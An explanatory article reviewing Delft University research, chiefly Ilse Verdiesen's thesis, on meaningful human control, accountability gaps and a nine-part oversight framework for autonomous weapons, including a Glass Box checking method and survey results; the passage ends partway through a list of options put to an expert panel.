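# Delft research on human oversight of autonomous weapons

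## Why human control may not be enough for accountability

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves once a person has decided to deploy them. Critics fear that they will behave unpredictably, that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions offends human dignity, and that nobody will be held accountable when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The usual proposal in the diplomatic debate is to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that most parties support but define differently. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have argued that such control is necessary but will not ensure accountability unless institutions also oversee the weapon and the people who use it.

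The 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology brings together ethicists and philosophers from the four Dutch technical universities, in Delft, Eindhoven, Enschede and Wageningen. Some of the Delft researchers who work on these questions belong to it. Ilse Verdiesen, who did most of the work on oversight, was a part-time doctoral candidate in the ICT group of Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management rather than at the centre, according to her biographical note. She is an army officer, a lieutenant colonel according to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024), and served in Bosnia and Afghanistan. She defended her thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), on 3 April 2024. The Royal Netherlands Army supported her doctorate, and she thanks it for allowing her to do independent research.

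Her supervisors were Virginia Dignum, who leads a research group on responsible AI at Umeå in Sweden, and Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher in Delft's section for ethics and philosophy of technology. Before he helped make the case for going beyond control, Santoni de Sio had written a detailed philosophical account of meaningful human control with his colleague Jeroen van den Hoven.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

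States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Verdiesen uses one that two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV (on international affairs) and the CAVV (on public international law), wrote in 2015 and kept in 2021. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, without human intervention, after a human decides to deploy it. The people who deploy it do so on the understanding that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention", and much of the later argument depends on this condition.

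Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a rival definition in 2022, after comparing twelve from states and international bodies. They wanted one that took no side in the political dispute. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to learn, meaning that it can change the rules by which it does this. Its users deploy it to exert physical force on an object or a person, and it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's help. A weapon can meet this definition whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of it.

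Verdiesen calls Taddeo and Blanchard's definition a valuable addition to the debate but keeps the Dutch one, because theirs leaves out preset criteria and the human decision to deploy. She considers both imperative for responsible military use. This is a little odd as a reason for choosing a definition, since a weapon irresponsibly released without preset criteria would not count as an autonomous weapon system under hers. She had a better reason available, which is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition covers only physical force and she wants to include weapons in the cyber domain. Their definition also includes weapons that a human can still call off. This difference matters most for her argument, but she does not give it as a reason.

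Verdiesen uses a formula from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is the goal or task, and y is whoever x is independent of. Suppose an operator chooses a drone's destination and the drone works out the route. The drone is then autonomous about the route with respect to the operator, but not about the destination. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. An agent with goal autonomy would set its own goals. Verdiesen holds that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has executive autonomy at most, because people set its goals and decide whether to deploy it.

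She also concludes that no human can exercise ongoing control over an agent with executive autonomy, but this does not follow. A taxi driver chooses the route, and the passenger can still tell him to stop. An engineer could build an abort signal into a drone that plans its own path. The clause in the Dutch definition, not executive autonomy, puts the weapon beyond human control after launch.

### Accountability and the gaps in it

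Verdiesen distinguishes several meanings of "responsibility", drawing on the work of Ibo van de Poel, a Delft philosopher of technology. Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning that A owes it to B to ensure that X happens. For example, a commander owes it to villagers to ensure that a drone's search area stops short of their houses. Responsibility can also be backward-looking, meaning that it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X after the event. Blame, liability and accountability are all backward-looking, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion.

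A person can be blamed only if they had the capacity to act responsibly, they contributed to the outcome by an act or an omission, and there is a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing. Accountability does not require wrongdoing. Verdiesen uses the definition given by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, an ombudsman or a professional board. Bovens is less sure about the general public, which can complain but usually cannot impose consequences. A pilot who followed every rule and still hit a family's car may be blameless, but he is still accountable if a board can call him in, hear his explanation and punish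 him if it is inadequate.

Verdiesen uses this distinction to point out that many authors who warn of an "accountability gap" are writing about blame or liability. Rebecca Crootof, for example, worries that an autonomous weapon could commit serious violations of the law of war for which no deployer, programmer, manufacturer or commander would be criminally liable. That gap in liability could exist even if a minister answered every question in parliament, and an officer could be fully liable without ever being asked to explain himself. Verdiesen nevertheless opens her thesis by citing these same authors on the danger of an accountability gap, so their agreement supports her account of the problem less than it seems to.

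She identifies three gaps of her own, all in accountability, one for each layer of Jan van den Berg's model of cyberspace. Suppose a drone fires on a farmer's truck.

- If its makers built it so that nobody can retrieve information about its decisions, the crew cannot explain the shot. This is a technical accountability gap.
- If the drone keeps a full log that an engineer could read but the crew cannot, for want of skill or knowledge, the gap is socio-technical. Verdiesen adds that operators may also lack the motivation to interpret the machine when no mechanism exists to hold them to account.
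- If the crew can read the log perfectly well and no court, inspector or committee ever calls for it, there is a governance accountability gap. This can hurt the crew too, since it leaves people at the bottom without protection against decisions and omissions higher up.

If a log is missing or the crew cannot read it, the problem has something to do with the machine. But there may also be no one to request the log, and that could just as well happen after a strike by a piloted aircraft.

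### What meaningful human control requires

The British organisation Article 36 put meaningful human control at the centre of the debate from 2013 onwards, before the term had an agreed meaning. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a primer for the Center for a New American Security, listed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use. Verdiesen objects that the list would apply to any weapon, autonomous or not. She also finds it narrow, because it covers only one operator and one machine and leaves out the organisation around them.

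In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism in them that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia does not meet the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they turn each condition into a requirement on the whole arrangement of people and machines.

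The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it meets this condition depends partly on how it would behave in other circumstances. It must register children at the target if, and only if, they are there. If the figures turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander might have different reasons, and the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, but relied on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy vehicles by a similarly incidental feature could do well in trials and still fail the condition.

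Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly direct moral reactions at that person for what it does. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits exactly but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though none intends any misuse.

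In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's proposal that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a targeting procedure such as NATO's before launch, even if no operator is involved in the attack itself. They agree that morally relevant control can be distant in space and time, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering and its crew's training. Requiring her to judge these things does not make her able to do so. Meaningful human control also does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have it under meaningful human control, which is part of why she is culpable.

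Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, then extended the range of possible controllers. They ranked reasons by how closely they bear on what a machine does, from the intention to brake, through the plan to get home, to norms and values, which a government may express in law. To the extent that a system responds to the more distant reasons, a company, a society or a state can have it under meaningful control. Their example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's nearest reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time, but not to his more general intention of arriving safely. They did not analyse a weapon, although the law of armed conflict looks like an obvious counterpart to traffic law. Later Delft work has also kept to road vehicles,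 as in Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

Veluwenkamp (2022) sets out a philosophical difficulty with the account in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. He argues that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons, the ones that really count for or against an action. If tracking is also to help decide who is responsible, those reasons must be relative to the agent. The account then conflicts with theories that hold that reasons are the same for everyone, including many versions of consequentialism. Anyone who has to inspect a weapon faces a more practical problem, because somebody must decide whose reasons are relevant before anyone can check whether a drone tracked them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the definition and still disagree about whose reasons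 are relevant.

### From control to oversight

Verdiesen gives several grounds for thinking that meaningful human control will not suffice. Different fields define control differently, which breeds confusion, and the literature on weapons offers no consistent concept that one could put to use. Her main argument, though, comes from the nature of the weapon. It can be set out like this:

1. In engineering and in the military, to control something is to have the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly.
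2. Once someone has launched an autonomous weapon, no human can intervene.
3. So nobody has that kind of control after launch, and a requirement of human control cannot by itself secure accountability.

That no human can intervene is true here because the definition makes it true. A weapon with a working override falls outside the argument, even though Taddeo and Blanchard would count it as autonomous and many people who worry about these weapons would too. (An override may of course be worth little to an operator who has half a second to use it, but that would be a different argument, and one that needs evidence about operators.)

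Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it is usually clear whom to question about it, because the person who gave the order could have prevented the outcome by not giving it. If autonomous weapons are different, the more likely reason is that whoever launches one may not know exactly what it will hit. Being unable to stop it makes this worse, but many ordinary weapons cannot be stopped either.

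The claim about what control means can also be challenged. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed tracking and tracing so that control would not depend on direct intervention. Verdiesen acknowledges this, writing that on their account meaningful human control does not always require the direct power of a human controller or an operator in constant interaction with the machine. As it stands, her argument counts against the narrow notion of control but not the broad one.

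She replies, as do Santoni de Sio and Dignum, that even the broad notion includes no institution to which anyone must answer. Accountability needs strong mechanisms to oversee, discuss and verify what the system did. The reasoning comes from Bovens, who treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, laws and directives are also forms of control, but none is in itself a procedure for explaining one's conduct to a forum. For example, a designer satisfies the tracing condition if she understands the weapon and understands that others may judge her for what it does, even if no one ever questions her about it.

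The claim that human control may not be enough for accountability seems right, but it needs qualifying because the literature on control does include institutions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 paper counts an appropriate system of social and legal rules as a necessary component of meaningful human control, and it holds that designers should design social and institutional practices too. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose later work Verdiesen criticises for disregarding governance, want human control to secure the conditions for criminal responsibility. That makes little sense without a criminal court, which is a forum. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify who sits on the forum, what evidence it can demand, or what it can do about an unsatisfactory answer.

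Philip Alston's 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council supports Verdiesen's conclusion better than the example of a weapon that nobody can call back, although she cites him only as one of several authors on gaps. The report covers targeted killings, in which states or their agents deliberately kill a particular person who is not in their custody. The case does not depend on autonomous weapons, since people chose the victims. Alston still found an "accountability vacuum" because states had not disclosed what safeguards they had or how they would investigate and punish wrongful killings. Outsiders had no way to make the people in control account for what they did. An institution cannot call back a launched drone any more than its operator can, but it can require records before the launch and ask for them afterwards.

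Verdiesen and her supervisors propose comprehensive human oversight, a nine-part grid that combines technical, socio-technical and governance control before, during and after a weapon's use. Verdiesen told TU Delft that her structure assigns responsibility for the weapon's actions by "identifying a supervisor". Under Bovens's definition, this supervisor is the actor, and the grid's governance layer has to provide the forum.

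## The nine-part oversight framework and the gaps it finds

Verdiesen and her supervisors took the layers of their grid from Van den Berg's model of cyberspace, which has technology at its centre, surrounded by the people who use it and then by the institutions that govern those people. Dividing each of these three layers into the periods before, during and after deployment gives nine blocks, each of which should contain some means of control.

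Control means something different in each layer. In the technical layer, it is a feedback loop, as in a thermostat, which compares the temperature with the setting and acts on the difference. In the socio-technical layer, it means influencing how someone or something behaves. In the governance layer, it means an institution supervises what people do. Verdiesen then looked in each block for an instrument that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons.

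| Block | What should happen there | Dutch instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance, before | Institutions set up forums and settle who answers to whom | Mission mandate |
| 2. Governance, during | An institution oversees the weapon's use | Targeting process |
| 3. Governance, after | A forum demands an account and can impose sanctions | Post-mission review |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Operators set limits and know what the weapon can and cannot do | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility |
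| 5. Socio-technical, during | Operators understand what the weapon is doing and supervise it | Forward air controller |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Operators assess what the weapon did and account for it | After-action report |
| 7. Technical, before | The weapon receives the right input | Weapon control status |
| 8. Technical, during | The weapon checks its results against its goal | Guidance, in missiles that have it |
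| 9. Technical, after | People can verify the result and the process behind it | Battle damage assessment |

Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate that sets out the troops' tasks but does not cover the use of weapons. Rules of engagement specify when and against whom the troops may use force. Command relationships define who gives orders to whom, and the area of responsibility is the territory assigned to a commander. The weapon control status, set after a deliberation, determines how freely troops may fire a particular weapon.

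The military plans its attacks in a cycle called the targeting process. A commander states the aims, staff develop targets and work out which weapons would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. During the mission, a forward air controller directs attacks from the air and can control the release of a weapon more or less tightly. Some missiles have a feedback loop in flight, but most weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have none after launch.

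A battle damage assessment then establishes whether an attack had the intended effect and what else it damaged. The Dutch forces file an after-action report each time they use a weapon, and it goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. When the mission is over, parliament receives a review, which the government publishes online with the rules of engagement and the number of times the troops used weapons. A second review follows five years later only if the government asks for one.

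### How information passes between the blocks

Before an attack, information moves down the grid. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the choice of weapon control status and guide the air controller. After an attack, it moves back up. The damage assessment goes into the after-action report, and the after-action reports should go into the post-mission review.

Lessons from one mission can then change the next. In the lower two layers, the armed forces can make these changes themselves, for example by amending the rules of engagement based on after-action reports. In the governance layer, lessons often do not lead to changes because the Netherlands reviews the mission but the UN or NATO writes the mandate. Verdiesen points out that it is hard to get one country's view into a multilateral document.

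Verdiesen recommends closing this loop with a scheme that Gigler and colleagues based on the World Bank's experience of collecting feedback from citizens. The scheme requires designers of a feedback process to settle its purpose, participants, procedure, tools and norms. She suggests that the committee that carries out a state's Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons, could act on a forum's findings. This would help with faults in a weapon, but the committee has no say over a UN mandate, so the loop she described would remain open.

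### A drone guarding a road

In the scenario Verdiesen uses throughout her thesis, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices. The drone flies by itself, carries air-to-ground missiles, and has software that recognises faces, weapons and explosives. Its programming keeps it out of a restricted zone and away from an area of electronic warfare, and gives it several options for engaging a threat. The drone detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. When she wrote, all these features existed separately, but she knew of no deployed weapon that combined them.

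Suppose the troops' mandate (block 1) is to keep the road open. The rules of engagement (block 4) allow force against members of an armed group who threaten them, and someone sets the drone to attack only if its identification is at least 99% certain (block 7). In Verdiesen's worked example, the drone identifies three people behind the rock, with 99% confidence, as members of an opposing group aiming weapons at the soldiers, and it attacks. In flight, the drone compares what it detects with its criteria (block 8), but no operator supervises its choice (block 5) and no outside institution is watching (block 2).

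Afterwards the Ministry of Defence examines the damage assessment (block 9) as part of its after-action review (block 6). It discovers that the software was 100% confident about two of the people but only 97% confident about the third. The average is (100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99, so the drone met the condition for the group but not for each person in it. An outside audit committee (block 3) finds that the technical requirements specified an average. The makers correct the requirement, and an Article 36 committee reviews the drone before it flies again.

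Verdiesen calls this a toy example and uses it only to show that feedback can travel round the grid. It also shows where the fault was. Somebody wrote an ambiguous requirement before launch, and a reviewer could have caught it at that point by asking what the 99% referred to. A person watching the drone live would have seen "99%" and had no reason to object. So in the one case that Verdiesen works through from beginning to end, the useful work takes place before and after the flight, and the two blocks that she goes on to identify as gaps make no difference. (An auditor might also worry less about the 97% than about software that reports complete certainty about two people behind a rock.)

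### The two gaps

Verdiesen filled in the grid three times. She found nothing in the academic literature for block 2. She found something in Dutch practice for every block, because the targeting process continues during a mission. She found two gaps for autonomous weapons. No independent institution oversees the weapon while it is in use (block 2), and nobody controls the specific actions it takes to reach its goal (block 5). She links the missing institution to the governance accountability gap and the missing control to the socio-technical accountability gap.

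The gap in block 5 follows from her definition, which covers only weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Finding it therefore doesn't require studying Dutch practice, and nobody can fill it. The finding is even odder given her account of ongoing control, which she takes from Madalina Busuioc's work on European agencies. There, ongoing control means specifying an agent's goals and leaving the specific actions to the agent. By that standard, a drone that chose its own route could be under ongoing control, and the operator of a fully autonomous weapon lacks the power to change its goal after launch.

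With most ordinary missiles, a person chooses the target before launch. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses a borderline case, the British Brimstone missile, which can search a "kill box" that its operator marks out and hit what it finds there. An earlier version worked only this way. The Royal Air Force could not use it under the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. In this case, an instrument in block 4 prevented a gap in block 5.

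The gap in block 2 is harder to assess, because Verdiesen's own survey of Dutch practice fills it. She objects that no independent body monitors the targeting process. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards. Her objection is fair, but she presents both gaps as arising when autonomy enters weapon systems, and the gap in block 2 exists for piloted aircraft too, since no independent body monitors their targeting either. She also applies the test of independence unevenly, because she counts block 1 as filled even though NATO may command the mission for which it issues the mandate.

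A better reason to doubt that the targeting process fills block 2 for these weapons is that a weapon that loiters for hours may pick its own target long after the planning has finished. The process works well when staff know the target in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. Civilians may arrive after the planning ends, and the state then still owes them care but has no way to provide it.

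During an engagement, an outside committee would be slower than an operator because it would be further from the battlefield and have less information. In the road scenario, only seconds may pass between the movement behind the rock and an attack on the soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that faster weapons will reduce even a trained operator to "perfunctory supervision", and add that people tend to trust a machine too much when their only task is to overrule it. If the attack cannot be stopped, as the definition requires, the committee could not intervene.

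Verdiesen wants a monitor mainly because, she argues, no institution could otherwise confirm later that the conduct someone must account for took place. But a tamper-proof record might provide that evidence as well as a live observer, as flight recorders do for air accident investigators. In her own simulation, Verdiesen also assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so no monitor could receive anything until it landed.

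An independent body could still provide useful oversight during a campaign if it worked at the campaign's pace. It could inspect target criteria between flights, or ground a type of drone after one bad strike until someone had explained the strike. This would count as oversight during deployment if "deployment" means the weeks in which a force uses a weapon rather than the minutes the weapon is in the air. Verdiesen's scenario is about the minutes in the air. She acknowledges that it is tactical and that a scenario at a higher level of command might reveal different problems.

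Verdiesen begins by naming a technical accountability gap, which opens when nobody can retrieve information about a machine's decisions, but she leaves it out of her findings. For an ordinary bomb, a damage assessment is a reasonable check on the result. For an autonomous weapon, block 9 should also let people understand the process behind the result, and they can't learn from a survey of the damage why the software mistook a shepherd for a fighter. The 97% in the road example could only have come from a log. Yet Verdiesen also places the damage assessment in block 9 for autonomous weapons and reports no gap there. She seems to have checked whether each block contained an instrument, but not whether the instrument could still do the block's job. Block 9 can't do its job unless the weapon keeps a usable log, and block 1 looks doubtful as well, since a mandate that lists tasks does not set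 up a forum.

In 2021 Verdiesen and her supervisors listed three possible remedies for later study: a monitoring process in block 2, a mechanism in block 5 that might draw on the broad notion of meaningful human control, and a mechanism in block 8 to control the weapon's goal. They expected that any of these might require changes in other blocks. Real intervention in block 5 would mean not using fully autonomous weapons. A mechanism in block 8 could make the weapon behave better, but a machine that corrects itself does not account to anyone for its actions. The thesis pursues the remaining option, monitoring, with the Glass Box, a method of checking a system's inputs and outputs without opening it. This method works around the technical gap but does not close it.

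### Three rival accounts of control

Towards the end of her thesis, Verdiesen considers three newer attempts to make meaningful human control usable. She places all three in the socio-technical layer and concludes that they disregard governance and so offer nothing new on oversight. If she is right, her grid is the only one of the four that addresses governance.

There are two ways to go about the task, according to the slides for *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021). One can specify which arrangements of people and weapons are permissible, or one can state general criteria that any arrangement has to meet, whatever the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini do the former. They want human control to prevent attacks on civilians when a weapon malfunctions, to keep someone criminally responsible for war crimes, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions about people's lives.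 They distinguish five levels of control:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

If-then rules assign these levels to situations according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, L4 is enough if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells in a sufficiently orderly environment. When commanders have planned an attack on a known target, an operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour call for levels closer to L1 and L2. Those two levels are also the default for every weapon that states have not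 agreed to treat as an exception. The rules exclude L5 unless the limits on time and space are so narrow that one can reliably trace the choice of target to the operators.

The road drone would not pass because it attacks people, operates at L5, and is used beside a road that civilians may use. Verdiesen instead asks who should oversee the same drone. This difference has little to do with layers, but it is the largest practical one between the two approaches.

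Her claim that Amoroso and Tamburrini disregard governance is wrong. They propose a treaty with transparency obligations and verification procedures. States would have to notify one another of any exception they wanted, give ethical and legal reasons for it and decide on it together. They also examine national weapons reviews and find them too weak without shared rules, because criteria differ between countries and change over time. Their example is an American directive that restricts autonomous targeting but lets senior officials override the restriction. All this belongs in the governance layer, most of it in block 1. However, apart from the criminal courts, they provide no forum that would examine a particular strike and hold the people behind it to account.

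Steven Umbrello combines two "levels of abstraction", meaning two ways of looking at the same weapon. For the design level he uses the Delft account of tracking and tracing. For the operational level he relies on Merel Ekelhof's description of a conventional air strike, in which a pilot attacks a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Others have already supplied the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the choice of weapon, the aim points and the forecast. The pilot never sees the compound. An onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, which then guide themselves to the target. On this account, the control that matters lies with the organisation, and very little of it with the pilot. Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem, provided that military planning constrains the weapon and its designers have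 made it responsive to the right people's reasons.

Verdiesen reads Umbrello's account as one of human-machine interaction. But his operational level consists largely of the targeting process, which she places in block 2, in the governance layer, when the Dutch army does it. To be consistent, she would have to count it as governance in his account too. She could reply that targeting is not independent, and that would be a good objection to Umbrello, whose account includes institutions that control the weapon but none that would question them. He says that a disproportionate killing should be traced back through the history of the weapon's design and use, and that deploying a weapon outside meaningful human control would be unlawful, but he does not say who would do the tracing or give the ruling.

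Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state general criteria. As Verdiesen reports them, a system of people and AI should have four properties:

- It has an explicit moral domain of operation, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the system and its surroundings.
- The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control it.
- The AI's actions are linked to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

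Verdiesen's claim is strongest here. Somebody has to draw the boundaries of the moral domain and grant the authority, but the four properties do not identify an institution to do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, which is close to her position.

One of the three accounts leaves governance largely unspecified, one includes a good deal of it, and one includes military institutions but no independent ones. Verdiesen's claim would have been better supported if she had said only that none of them specifies which body should receive an account of a strike, and when.

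*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* makes the boundary between control and accountability look less sharp than she draws it. It treats accountability as one element of control, along with awareness, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), control of the context, and predictability. Awareness comes first because it informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and helps people predict what the weapon will do. Awareness can fail when operators are badly trained, trust the machine too much, or know too little about the place where it is operating. If accountability depends on awareness in this way, better training before launch may improve it more than a new monitor during the flight.

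*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) offers a more recent answer to the responsibility gap. It appeals to collective responsibility and recommends prohibiting weapons that leave humans out of the loop, while accepting some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions. Such a ban would remove the weapons that create the gap in block 5, but supervised weapons would still lack the independent body missing from block 2.

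The grid still needs testing. Verdiesen revised it in response to discussions with academic, military and industry experts and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. But she writes that it has not had a rigorous scientific review because of a lack of time, and that she applied it to only one case, the airborne drone. She proposes trying it on self-driving cars, firefighting and disaster relief. A comparison with a piloted aircraft would be more informative, because it would show which of the gaps autonomy creates.

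## How values become checks, with an expert panel and a simulated drone mission

Verdiesen turned to the Glass Box to fill the two gaps in her grid. This method checks whether an AI system respects a value such as fairness, without looking inside the system. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, one of Verdiesen's supervisors, devised it at Umeå University for AI in general. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) uses the example of a bank that decides on mortgages with AI.

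### From a value to a check

The method begins with interpretation, in which the people concerned take a value and agree on norms that count as respecting it in a particular context. For the bank, one norm of fairness might be that customers get a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of their expected income. Each norm then becomes a requirement on the system's inputs or outputs. For example, respecting privacy might mean that the bank asks customers only for what they already tell the tax agency, which would require that nobody enters any other data. Every link between a value, a norm and a requirement has the form "X counts as Y in context C", so a critic who thinks the bank has misunderstood fairness can point to the link that is wrong.

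In the observation stage, people or software test each requirement. They use the results to work out which norms the system has met, and then which values it has met based on those norms.

Some norms are much easier to check than others. An inspector needs only one customer's file to check the 30% rule, but needs many files and a definition of "similar" to check that the bank treats similar customers alike. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest treating customers as similar if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes are within $100 of each other and their loans are within $5,000. They point out that such choices can introduce bias. A rule can also be too strict or too loose. If the bank may never charge more than one and a half times the central bank's interest rate, it cannot charge any interest when that rate falls to zero. A rule that adds two percentage points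 to the central bank's rate always works, but may not guarantee much fairness.

Aler Tubella and colleagues write in their abstract that they can guarantee adherence to the value as long as inputs and outputs stay within the box. This is too strong, because a bank that chose its norms badly could pass every test and still be unfair. Later in the paper, they say more carefully that checking the requirements approximates checking the value.

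### The weapon as a black box

Verdiesen adapts the method by applying norms to the operators as well as the machine, so a skipped safety check counts as a violation too. She also adds a review stage, in which a forum holds someone to account for violations and its findings shape the norms for the next mission. The norms need updating whenever the place, purpose or organisation changes. She regards this updating as a form of human oversight in itself, because people have to consider the risks of each new situation.

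She wants everyone involved in a deployment to help write its norms, including the operators and ideally legal advisers. This may be hard to arrange for weapons. *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the classified nature of weapon design among the threats to *Value Sensitive Design*, a family of methods that brings moral deliberation into the early stages of design.

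Verdiesen treats the weapon as a black box. Manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who must respond to a violation may not have the training to understand it. A check that ignores the internal workings can also be used on weapons with a different kind of AI.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to inspection for an army than for the general public, since a defence ministry can refuse to buy a weapon that it may not inspect. Verdiesen's (2017) master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, had used the value of accountability to derive very different requirements. The weapon would display its decision tree and the images it had used to tell combatants from non-combatants. An independent body such as a war tribunal could download the changes the software had made to itself through learning. An investigator could use this material to examine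 why a drone fired at a farmer, whereas a Glass Box alone would let them establish only that the drone broke a rule.

### A survey about a drone strike

Interpretation has to start from somebody's values. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, tried to identify these values in two experiments. One had 239 respondents from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (149 military and 90 civilian). The other had 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

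All of them read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. It detects a car approaching at speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and it identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road. In one version a human operates the drone and in another it is autonomous. The third version adds that the autonomous drone deliberates and weighs the pros and cons before deciding. Each respondent rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). These are some of the mean ratings:

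| Group and statement | Human-operated | Autonomous | Autonomous, deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry: the drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Ministry: the drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67 | 72 |
| Ministry: I can trust the drone in future | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| Ministry: the drone is to blame | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| Online: the drone's actions worry me | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Online: the drone is to blame | 29 | 49 | 50 |

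In the online group, dignity scored between 29 and 31 and trust between 40 and 43, whichever version people read. So only the ministry's staff saw the autonomous drone as less respectful of human dignity, although Verdiesen and colleagues attribute this view to both groups in their abstract. Both groups did worry more about the autonomous drone. The researchers concede that anxiety is an emotion rather than a moral value, and it is hard to see what norm one would derive from it.

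The ratings for blame are harder to interpret. When a human operated the drone, ministry staff blamed the drone more and online respondents blamed it much less. But the statement was about the drone, so respondents who blamed the operator had no way to say so. Verdiesen had also asked about the commander in two pilot studies for the master's thesis. In the second, which had 709 online respondents, people blamed the commander much less when a weapon that could learn, or that was sometimes unpredictable, made a mistake. If that result holds up, people may excuse commanders when the weapon's behaviour is hardest to foresee. Verdiesen dropped the question from the final survey, although this result seems more relevant to an accountability gap than anything in that survey.

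The ministry's results also have a sampling problem. Verdiesen sent the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on, and she could not check whether anyone answered twice because she could not collect personal details. Only 64 people completed the human-operated version, compared with 96 for the plain autonomous one. Some people may have expected a survey about autonomous weapons and given up when they got an ordinary drone. If so, the groups may have differed before they read about the strike. She also mentions a possible software fault, which would be less serious. She preregistered a hypothesis only about whether people attribute a mind to the weapon, and treated the comparisons of values as exploratory.

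### Twelve experts and six options

For her doctorate, Verdiesen put a list of values, taken partly from the survey, before a panel of experts. She invited 33 people and 14 took part, in online sessions of six and eight. Twelve gave usable answers. They came from the Ministry of Defence, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation. She presented the road-clearing scenario and asked them to rank six options, from most to least acceptable:

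- A: The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
- B: It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: It recognises the weapons and attacks automatically.
- D: It also identifies all three people by their faces, with 99% confidence, as members of an opposing group, and attacks automatically.
- E: It makes the same identification as in D, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
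- F: None of these is acceptable.

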